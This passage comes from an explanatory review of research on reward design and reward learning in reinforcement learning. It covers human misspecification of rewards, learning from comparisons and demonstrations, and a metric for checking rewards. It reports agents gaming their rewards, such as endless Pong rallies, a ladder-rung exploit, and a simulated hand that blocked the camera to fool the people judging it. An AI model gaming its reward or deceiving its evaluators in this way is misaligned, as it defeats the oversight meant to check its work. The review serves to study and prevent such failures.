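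The follow-up tests are a little more encouraging. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5). When Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on it at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the rewards that had originally come first there. This reward is the metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Since every game lasts exactly 200 steps, neither change affects the optimal policy. For PPO and A2C, the plain metric (0, 0, 1, 1) was the best of all 107 rewards. But staying close to the metric doesn't always help. At the higher learning rate, agents trained on the rescaled metric were free of hunger for about 27 steps per game, compared with 38 for agents trained on the best reward there.

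Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting among the participants. They counted those who had dropped a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, gave at least four more hunger-free steps per game than the reward they submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had done this. P20, for example, tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which gave about 28 hunger-free steps per game with the algorithm DDQN, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which gave 0.2.

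This count is generous, because somebody who dropped three rewards had nine chances to meet the criterion, three for each algorithm. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. Overfitting was within the rules of the session, which asked for the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. It becomes a problem when somebody else uses the reward. That happens often, since 15 of the 24 people in the survey had started from a reward that another person had written. Tuning a reward to one algorithm can also make a comparison with another algorithm unfair.

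Researchers who automate reward design have run into a similar difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code and revises it after seeing how the trained agents did. The researchers tested 30 ways of organising this process, some from earlier work and some of their own. Only four clearly helped across tasks and methods, and many of the researchers' own ideas made little difference. This suggests that experience with one task and one method is a poor guide to others, though it isn't evidence about people who write rewards by hand.

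### What people without training can foresee

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, got a more favourable result from people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a self-driving taxi that had to charge its battery. A reward was a table of scores, each given for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end.

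Fifteen people predicted behaviour from a reward or a goal by choosing the matching video from three. Another 15 did the reverse, watching a video and writing a reward and a goal to produce the behaviour it showed. Rani and colleagues used value iteration to check whether each reward led to that behaviour. Everyone did all three tasks with both rewards and goals, so each cell in the first two rows of this table covers 45 answers.

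| | Rewards | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right video | 91% | 93% |
| Wrote a correct specification, main study | 47% | 18% |
| First follow-up, with clearer videos | 67% | 73% |
| Second follow-up, without actions | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. The 18% resulted mostly from one misunderstanding. Many participants listed everything that had been true along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot put the suitcase down before the end. No behaviour can satisfy such a list. A reward table, by contrast, can include scores for intermediate steps.

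The first follow-up used videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and the advantage of rewards disappeared. But only five people took part, so the 73% and 67% are 11 and 10 answers out of 15. In the second follow-up, 15 people worked on the suitcase task alone and scored facts without reference to actions. The two forms did equally well, and Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions had helped people write rewards in the main study. That is doubtful, because the success rate for rewards was higher without the actions (67% against 47%), and the easier mix of tasks might account for the difference. The safest reading is that the two forms are about equally hard to get right once people understand what a goal is.

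In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify than rewards. Writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and participants rated it as noticeably more effort.

The 91% from people with no training is compatible with the failures of trained designers in Hungry Thirsty, because participants in the prediction task only had to recognise the right behaviour among three. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Designers have to think of an unwanted behaviour before they can check whether their reward favours it. P25 had no video of an agent standing at the water, drinking endlessly, to compare with one of an agent fetching food.

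The tasks in *Goals vs. Rewards* were also easier. They were deterministic, and Rani and colleagues note that their agents couldn't get stuck in loops. In Hungry Thirsty, the unwanted behaviour is a loop, and designers need probabilities to work out what a trip to the food is worth. A reward in *Goals vs. Rewards* also had to work only for the situation in the video, while a reward in Hungry Thirsty had to work in 12 layouts. The matching 47% success rates are therefore a coincidence and don't mean that training makes no difference.

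Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study still made some other behaviour equally good, as the reward in the boat race did. Different people did the two tasks, so the results can't show whether those who predict behaviour well also write better rewards. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) examines what people infer about an agent's learning from watching it. Designers who work by trial and error rely on this skill whenever they watch an agent and decide what to change. It is related to, but different from, predicting what an agent will do before it is trained. The paper's larger study used a Q-learning agent that crosses an 8 × 8 grid and a simulated robot that pushes a box of medicine across a table to a patient.

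### Rewards that researchers published

Students with an hour to spare might have been careless, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined rewards that researchers had used in published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied 10 in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks to the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

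| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19, perhaps 15 |
| Does it rank two drives differently from people? | 7 of 9 give a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Does it make too high a risk of crashing worthwhile? | 9 of 9 |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | no blatant case, one mild one |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | 10 of 10 |
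| Does it count the same outcome twice? | no count given |
| Did the researchers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task specification? | 9 of 10 |

The fifth result depends on a judgement of what a driving reward ought to include, as Knox and colleagues admit. The second is the most striking and needs only simple arithmetic. In a lecture, Knox compares a parked car with one that gets +1 for each of four stretches of road and then −1 for crashing. The car that crashes ends with a return of +3 and the parked car with 0, so crashing scores higher. A designer who looks at the reward for progress and the penalty for crashing separately finds both sensible, which is the same mistake P25 made.

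Two rewards passed this check and failed the next one. One of them, for crossing a junction with a poor view, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 per step. Without the step penalty, crossing scores better on average than staying put as long as fewer than one attempt in 11 ends in a collision. Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

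Designers have a practical reason to set the penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but reply that the designer could start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. Their calculations are limited because they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and because one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashing hurts nobody.

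The audit also doesn't show that cars trained on these rewards crash on purpose. A car that can complete the trip safely still earns more by doing so, and the flaw matters mainly when the car can't. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no blatant loopholes because trial and error had already removed them. When designers judge a reward by watching agents, they fix the faults they can see. They can't easily see that a reward makes a 9% risk of collision acceptable, because a moderately good agent looks the same whether its reward is too lenient or its training was too short.

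*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also on self-driving cars, argues that some of the checks are hard to carry out because nobody can verify by hand that a reward in such a complex domain doesn't encourage some unwanted behaviour. This objection applies more to searching for loopholes than to comparing crashing with staying parked, which requires calculating only two returns.

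Published rewards for simulated robots have similar gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the human-written rewards for walking and crawling in a standard collection of tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two researchers who rated the recordings found the movements of all nine unnatural. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers wrote scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. The ratings are weak evidence of what looks natural because they came from only two people, both on the research team, though few people would consider rocking in place to be walking.

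### Which causes the evidence supports

Judging states one at a time is the best-supported explanation of why people write misspecified rewards. Participants said aloud that they were doing this, and in P25's case, adding up the rewards shows how it led to the error. Booth and colleagues add that Knox and Stone found in 2015 that untrained people make a similar mistake when they give an agent feedback on its actions. It is less clear how much of the failure this explains. Booth and colleagues call the neglect of accumulation the main cause of invalid rewards in one place and "one candidate cause" in another. The second description is safer because 25 participants ranked the states but only 16 submitted an invalid reward, so at least nine ranked the states and still wrote a valid one. The study also had no comparison group that was asked to add up rewards instead.

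Testing too few layouts accounts for another part. At least 11 participants submitted a reward that was valid in the easier layouts but not in the hardest. Testing the reward with food and water far apart could have revealed the problem, although an agent might also fail to eat there because it was poorly trained.

Tuning a reward to one algorithm can lead to a different kind of misjudgement, in which the designer is right about which behaviour the reward favours but wrong about whether another agent will learn it. The experiments with thousands of rewards are strong evidence that this can happen. How often it causes harm outside such studies depends on how often people reuse a reward without retesting it.

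The evidence for all three causes comes mainly from a single toy grid environment. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested an aid for choosing between rewards with 11 practitioners, but it used a version of the same grid, so it adds little breadth. The audit of driving rewards, from a very different domain, confirms that experienced researchers publish rewards with the same kind of flaw, but it doesn't show that they arrived at them in the same way.

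Other explanations are plausible but have less evidence. Knox wonders in his lecture whether the word "reward" is harmful. In everyday life, people give a reward for something good that has already happened, which might encourage designers to score each state by how good it is in itself. An experiment could test this by calling the rewards "points towards a total" for half of the participants, but neither Booth and colleagues nor Rani and colleagues varied the wording.

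Designers may also imagine only cooperative strategies. Someone writing a reward for stacking blocks may picture a robot that is trying to stack blocks, and check the reward only against that robot. The flipped Lego brick and the boat in the lagoon fit this explanation well, but the designers could also have thought of these tricks and misjudged how much reward they would earn. *Goals vs. Rewards* doesn't separate the two explanations, because its videos showed participants the possible behaviours. Asking some participants to describe the agent's behaviour in their own words, and others to choose from videos, would show how much of the difficulty is in thinking of the behaviour at all. P23 had described an agent that stays at the water but still submitted a reward under which staying there can be the best policy, which suggests that failing to think of the behaviour isn't the whole problem.

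## How rewards are learned, and how agents exploit them

People who can't write a correct reward can often still recognise good behaviour or demonstrate it, and learned rewards rely on these abilities.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made comparisons practical for agents controlled by neural networks. Their method repeats four steps:

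1. The agent plays, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and pairs them up.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or skips the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward for each step, to the judgements so far.
4. The agent trains on the model's rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and its new behaviour provides new clips.

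The third step needs a formula that connects rewards with choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores, provides one. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards over the two clips, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the current reward model gives a total of 3 to a clip in which the snake eats, and 1 to a clip in which it wanders. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Only the difference between the totals matters, so two equal totals give 0.5. The prediction is off by 0.12 if the person prefers the first clip and by 0.88 if they prefer the second. Fitting changes the difference between the totals in proportion to this error, so the unexpected judgement would change it about seven times as much as the expected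 one.

People also press the wrong key sometimes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one judgement in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84. It also keeps the predicted probability of any choice from falling below 5%, which limits how much one slip on an obvious pair can distort the model.

The person judges whole clips, but the model has to assign a reward to each step. If the snake eats in one clip and not in the other, a reward for eating explains the person's choice. A reward for having the head next to the food also explains it, as long as the snake always eats after getting there in these clips. Only further comparisons can distinguish the two explanations.

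Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. If the clips are 25 steps long and the model adds 0.1 to every step, the totals rise from 3 and 1 to 5.5 and 3.5, but the difference is still 2, so the predicted preference stays the same. Christiano and colleagues set the level by shifting the rewards to an average of zero, which is convenient for training but adds no information about what the person wants.

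### Learning from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person plays and a program looks for a reward function under which that play would be optimal. But many reward functions fit the same play. A snake that always takes the shortest safe route to the food is optimal whether the reward for food is +1 or +10. Adding any potential-based shaping term also leaves that play optimal. Even a reward of 0 for everything fits, because every way of playing is then optimal.

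Some of these rewards favour different behaviour in new situations. If the expert stays one cell away from the walls, the right reward may penalise only collisions, or it may penalise being near a wall at all. His games can't show which is right if food never appears at the edge of the board. When food does appear there, the first reward favours fetching it, but the second may favour staying away.

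Programs choose among the candidates by making assumptions about the demonstrator, commonly that he takes better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The all-zero reward then fits the demonstrations badly, because under it he would choose at random. Such assumptions haven't always been enough. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites a 2018 test in which leading methods failed on Atari games despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning.

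An agent can also copy the demonstrator without any reward. This is simpler, but an agent that only copies can't become much better than the demonstrator.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a hard-coded reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent did. Some of the judgements came from contractors, who had read one or two sentences about each task and needed three to five seconds per pair of clips. Others were synthetic, made by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward.

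On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. The seven Atari games were harder. Synthetic comparisons brought agents close to ordinary training in Pong and BeamRider, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents usually did as well as with synthetic ones or slightly worse. The human results are less certain, because they come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the judgements for two of the robot tasks.

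The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged hopping robot to do backflips and land upright. This took less than an hour, which is probably less time than it would have taken to write a formula for a good backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on for ever. The reward model had captured only part of the game's reward. The early clips came from agents that played badly, and probably included few or no rallies like these. The judgements were synthetic, so human error wasn't the cause. If comparisons are collected throughout training, a labeller can correct the model once the new behaviour appears.

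Continuing to label doesn't help if the person can't see what is wrong from the view they are given. In one case from Krakovna and colleagues' overview, people judged a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as a real grasp.

### A frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons and demonstrations in nine games. The agent first copied a few games played by an expert, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. This beat copying alone in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the expert lost by 8 points on average and the agent won by 19. The demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely scores.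 Most pairs of clips then contain no points, and the resulting ties provide little information about the reward.

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent trained on a model that kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the reward from the model went up. By the test used for Pan and colleagues' experiments, this shows that the frozen model gave more reward to the worse behaviour.

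In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to pass a ladder to reach a key, but the agent waited on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues use the ladder as an example of a learned reward function rewarding a means as if it were an end. The agent can't keep fetching the same key, but it can stay on the rung indefinitely.

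The frozen models were almost certainly trained on synthetic comparisons, not on judgments from people who might have given the agent credit for getting close to the key. The researchers picked the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human labels. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise reward timing. If a model gives the reward slightly too early, the agent is rewarded for approaching the key and can stop there to collect the reward repeatedly. The snake can do the same with its head next to the food. In some runs, the program also added comparisons in which a clip from the expert always beat a clip from the early agent. This may have led the model to reward places on the expert's route even when nothing happened there.

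Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, people or the synthetic labeller could mark the exploit as bad once it became common, although performance still dropped temporarily in some runs. This is encouraging for games in which an agent can fail thousands of times without doing harm. It also means that a finished reward model isn't safe to hand to someone else, who may train a different agent on it.

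### Accurate on the test, wrong for the agent

A designer might check a reward model by testing it on comparisons it wasn't fitted to. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can pass this test and still produce useless agents. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. For each task, they fitted a model to 52,326 synthetic comparisons, trained agents on the model's rewards, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward.

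| | Arm | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Success, trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Learned reward of the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward of the agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |

The last two rows show that in every task, the unsuccessful agent earned more learned reward than the successful one. This rules out an exploration failure, so training the agent better would not have helped.

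In the feeding robot's recordings, for example, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. A reward that falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth fits those recordings, but so does one that rises as the spoon moves forward and keeps rising after it passes the mouth. Both give −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. When the spoon is 20 centimetres past the mouth, the first gives −20 and the second +20. The model had learned something like the second, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons couldn't reveal this, because they came from the same kind of recordings.

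In the arm task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the agent's performance. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion". It resembles the CoinRun agent's mistake, except that the CoinRun agent had a correct reward.

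A missing input can be just as harmful. When the reward model got no information about the food on the spoon, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information. A designer who tests the inputs by training an agent on a hard-coded reward would therefore approve inputs that are inadequate for learning a reward.

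Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect labellers. One chose the better clip only with the Bradley–Terry probability, and another skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. The models fitted to these judgements did at least as well on the test as a model fitted to perfect judgements, yet the agents trained on them did far worse. As a possible remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised agents for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the version they tried made the agents do even worse. They chose these tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is. The results do show that a test accuracy of 97% doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to train on.

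### People who judge progress

The Bradley–Terry formula, as used above, assumes that people add up the rewards inside a clip. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to do roughly this, by telling them to judge only events they saw in the clip. People find this hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues' contractors penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

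Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined what a program learns if people judge the quality of decisions. Suppose every step in a simplified Snake game gives a reward of −1, and the game ends when the snake eats. People compare two clips, each showing a snake that starts five cells from the food and takes two steps. The first snake ends three cells away and the second ends seven cells away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so if people judge by total reward, as is usually assumed, they will choose either clip with equal probability. Nearly everybody would choose the first. That snake has lost nothing compared with the best possible play, while the second will need four more steps in total than necessary. If people judge by this loss, which Knox and colleagues call regret, the predicted probability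 of choosing the first clip is 98%.

If people judge by regret, the reward model learns the advantage of each action. The advantage is the return from taking that action and then playing perfectly, minus the return from playing perfectly from the start. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. In this example, a step away from the food has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and requires another to get back.

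Treating the advantage as a reward is a mistake, but it doesn't change the optimal policy, because the best route earns 0 in total and every detour earns less. Knox and colleagues prove this in general. The advantage is also the reward that potential-based shaping produces when the potential is the optimal value function, so it makes learning easy. In their gridworlds, Q-learning agents learned faster from it than from the true reward. This may help explain why comparisons work as well as they do, even though people don't judge the way the formula assumes.

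Marklund and colleagues start from almost the same assumption and get a much worse result. In their model, people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If nothing in the environment is random, this predicts the same choices as regret for any two clips that start in the same state. But their reward model gives each state a reward regardless of the action. They prove that if people compare single moves in this way, the learned reward is the value of the state plus a constant.

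In their three-state example, with M = 100 and ε = 1/100, setting the learned reward of the common state to 0 gives about 97 for the instrumental state and 99 for the goal. An agent then earns 97 per step by staying in the instrumental state, but only 196 in about 102 steps, or 1.9 per step, by going through the full cycle. It therefore stays, although the true reward there is −1. With this learned reward, the agent stays for any M above about 1.01, so the goal doesn't need to be unusually valuable.

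The two results suggest that a learned reward is safer if the agent loses something by moving back or standing still, as it does with the advantage. Both results are mainly mathematical, and Knox and colleagues' experiments used synthetic comparisons that followed the regret formula. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret predicts real people's choices better than summed reward, but this doesn't show that regret describes those choices exactly, and Knox and colleagues don't claim that it does.

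### Rewards that never change sign

The advantage is harmless as a reward only if the best action in every state gets exactly 0. Comparisons can't guarantee this, because they don't determine the overall level of the rewards. In the simplified Snake game, a loop that returns the snake to where it started wastes four steps, so its advantages add up to −4. If the fitted model overestimates every step by 1.5, the same loop earns +2, which makes circling for ever better than eating.

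Knox and colleagues predicted that such loops would determine how agents behave. If any loop has a positive total, the best policy never ends the episode, and if all loops have negative totals, it always does. They checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. In each run they compared an agent trained with the learned advantages as rewards to one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal and the difference was small.

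The same bias can arise when a program learns from demonstrations. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. A programmer could set the agent's reward to −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, or to ln D, which is always negative. Both look sensible because both rise with D, so the agent gets more reward when it resembles the demonstrator more closely.

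Take a discount factor of 0.99. If a snake circles and the classifier gives its steps a D of 0.1, the positive formula pays 0.105 per step, or 10.5 for circling for ever. This is a survival bonus that nobody intended. Under the negative formula, a snake that imitates the expert almost perfectly, with a D of 0.9, gets −0.105 per step and −10.5 in total. A snake that kills itself on the first move, with a D of 0.1, gets only −2.3. The best available policy is to die, though no demonstrator did. (The classifier keeps changing during training, so these totals are only snapshots.)

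The level of the rewards doesn't matter if every episode has the same length. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both made their tasks continue without a visible end, but for a different reason. An episode that ends when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted all such information to come from the comparisons. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are common partly because learned rewards work badly without them.

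For their synthetic labels, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, whose size they had to choose. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, the agent never learned to surface because the penalty for running out of air was smaller than the reward it gained from the extra shooting time. The agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the game's own score. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the penalty and partly to comparisons that didn't convey how much rescuing divers was worth.

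Knox and colleagues suggest letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step. These steps give the rewards of other steps a fixed reference point. In their tests, the values of the best actions moved closer to 0 but did not reach it. They still warn that a bias towards or against ending the episode is common.

### People who misunderstand the environment

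A person's judgement also depends on what they think will happen next. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this with 211 people, most of them students at Arizona State University. All the participants helped plan routes for an elf with the same goal, to reach a cookie on a 6 × 12 grid without falling into a hole. Half, chosen at random, read that the ground was firm, and the other half read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Nobody saw the elf walk, so they couldn't check what they had read.

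The participants then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points to correct a route, and placed obstacles that made the elf plan again. People who had read about slippery ground favoured routes further from the holes, and the difference was about one standard deviation. The researchers found no sign that the difference depended on the kind of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to solve the problem.

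A calculation based on the slippery version of Shaheen and colleagues' environment shows what a reward model might learn, though they didn't train one. When the elf is in a cell next to a hole, it has a 1/3 chance of slipping in, which carries a penalty of 100. Suppose the direct route passes ten such cells, and a safe route is four steps longer, with a penalty of 1 per step. Somebody who believes the ground is slippery will choose the safe route, since even one cell next to a hole carries an expected loss of 33. But if the ground is firm and the program assumes the person knows this, taking four extra steps makes sense only if the person dislikes each of the ten cells by at least 0.4. An agent trained on this reward may always take the longer route, and more feedback from the same person would reinforce the error.

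The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the instructions changed the feedback. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about slipping were the whole reason, since those beliefs accounted for just over half of the effect when the pictures showed grass and about a third when they showed ice. Some participants may have just done what the text seemed to recommend. The instructions were also blunter than most misunderstandings in real projects, where a labeller might be only slightly wrong about how a robot brakes.

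### What learning removes, keeps and adds

When a reward is learned from human labels, the designer does not have to imagine every unwanted behaviour in advance, because the people labelling clips of the agent can see it when it happens. This works only while people keep labelling, and only for faults that are visible within a clip. For example, an endless Pong rally looks like competent play in a clip lasting a second and a half.

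The designer still has to write a specification, though now in English. For the hopping robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to put movement to the right first and to use height as a tiebreaker. For Breakout, their list of what counts as good play began with hitting the ball with the paddle. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors similar instructions, so the contractors' preference for easy hits in Breakout may have come partly from the researchers. The designer also still chooses the discount factor, the inputs and what happens at the end of an episode.

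Learning rewards from human comparisons also leaves open how much risk the agent should accept. People will nearly always prefer a clip in which the snake eats to one in which it wanders about, and prefer wandering to dying. These preferences are consistent with a death penalty of either 1 or 100. If food is worth +10 and there is nothing else to gain, eating is worthwhile up to a 91% risk of death under the first penalty, but only up to 9% under the second. As Ibarz and colleagues note, a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is. To narrow down the penalty, the labels would have to include harder choices, such as between a snake that eats three times and dies and one that eats nothing and lives.

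Some errors in learned rewards have no counterpart in hard-coded ones. A programmer who writes a distance formula for a spoon might forget to take the absolute value, but he wouldn't reward a robot arm for spinning because fast arms happened to do well in his recordings, or add a survival bonus because the rewards had to have some average. A hard-coded reward is also easier to inspect. A designer can use the formula to work out what a loop earns before any agent has tried it. A neural network's reward for a loop can be calculated too, but only once somebody has thought of the loop or an agent has found it.

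## Which methods help designers get a reward right

A program can learn a reward from comparisons between finished games, and a designer can use the same comparisons to check or improve a reward someone has already written.

### Ranking whole episodes

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward ranks whole episodes as the designer does. The designer says which episode in each pair is better, and a program ranks the same pairs by their returns. Let P be the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y those that only the designer ties. The coefficient is

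(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

This is Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards. Here it compares rankings of episodes, and its lowest value, −1, means the two rankings disagree on every pair.

The paper's example uses the returns from Knox's lecture on self-driving cars. One of the four "episodes" is really a gamble, a drive with a 10% chance of ending in a crash.

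| Episode | Return | Rank by return | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive with a 10% risk of crashing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four episodes make six pairs. Five are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient gives every pair equal weight. Another reward could rank these episodes as people do, except that it puts staying parked above safe arrival because the step penalties on the way exceed the reward for arriving. Its coefficient would also be 0.67, but under its optimal policy the car would never leave the parking space, whereas under the first reward a car that can drive safely still does. A designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the coefficient.

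Designers can compute the coefficient without having a correct reward for comparison or training a new agent for each version of the reward. In endless tasks, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the episodes in each pair start in the same way. In Snake, where games differ in length, adding a constant can change both the coefficient and the optimal policy.

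Someone still has to choose the episodes used to calculate the coefficient. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 episodes closely matched those based on 1,200. The researchers took varied episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards. If no episode shows an agent standing at the water and drinking, the coefficient can't show that a reward favours that behaviour.

### Tests with practitioners

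In the paper's user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The rewards came from Booth and colleagues' participants or were rescaled versions of theirs. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 episodes, supposedly by a domain expert, and watch the recordings. Each participant worked with three kinds of help:

| Help | Chose the better reward | Average time | Workload (1 to 7) |
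|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 661 s | 3.19 |
| Plus the coefficient | 93% | 334 s | 1.96 |
| Plus the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 393 s | 1.83 |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the reductions in time weren't. The times also don't include ranking the episodes.

The success rates are less impressive than they look because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which reward counted as better. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. The study shows that a good ranking contains enough information to choose between two rewards, but not that people can produce such a ranking themselves or that it helps them write a reward.

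Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the second point in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of clips by eye, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change of weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of test flights on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards.

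The standard error for the group of five was also 0.20, the largest possible for five success rates with that average, so one participant's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The coefficient probably helps, but one more success in the smaller group would have weakened the evidence considerably. Participants made 44 adjustments on average with the coefficient and 50 without it, so it didn't save much work.

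Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let a program learn the reward by maximising Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient. The original coefficient is unsuitable because it only counts pairs, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it the same. Soft-TAC replaces each count with tanh(α × difference in returns), a smooth curve that levels off at 1 for pairs in the right order and −1 for pairs in the wrong order.

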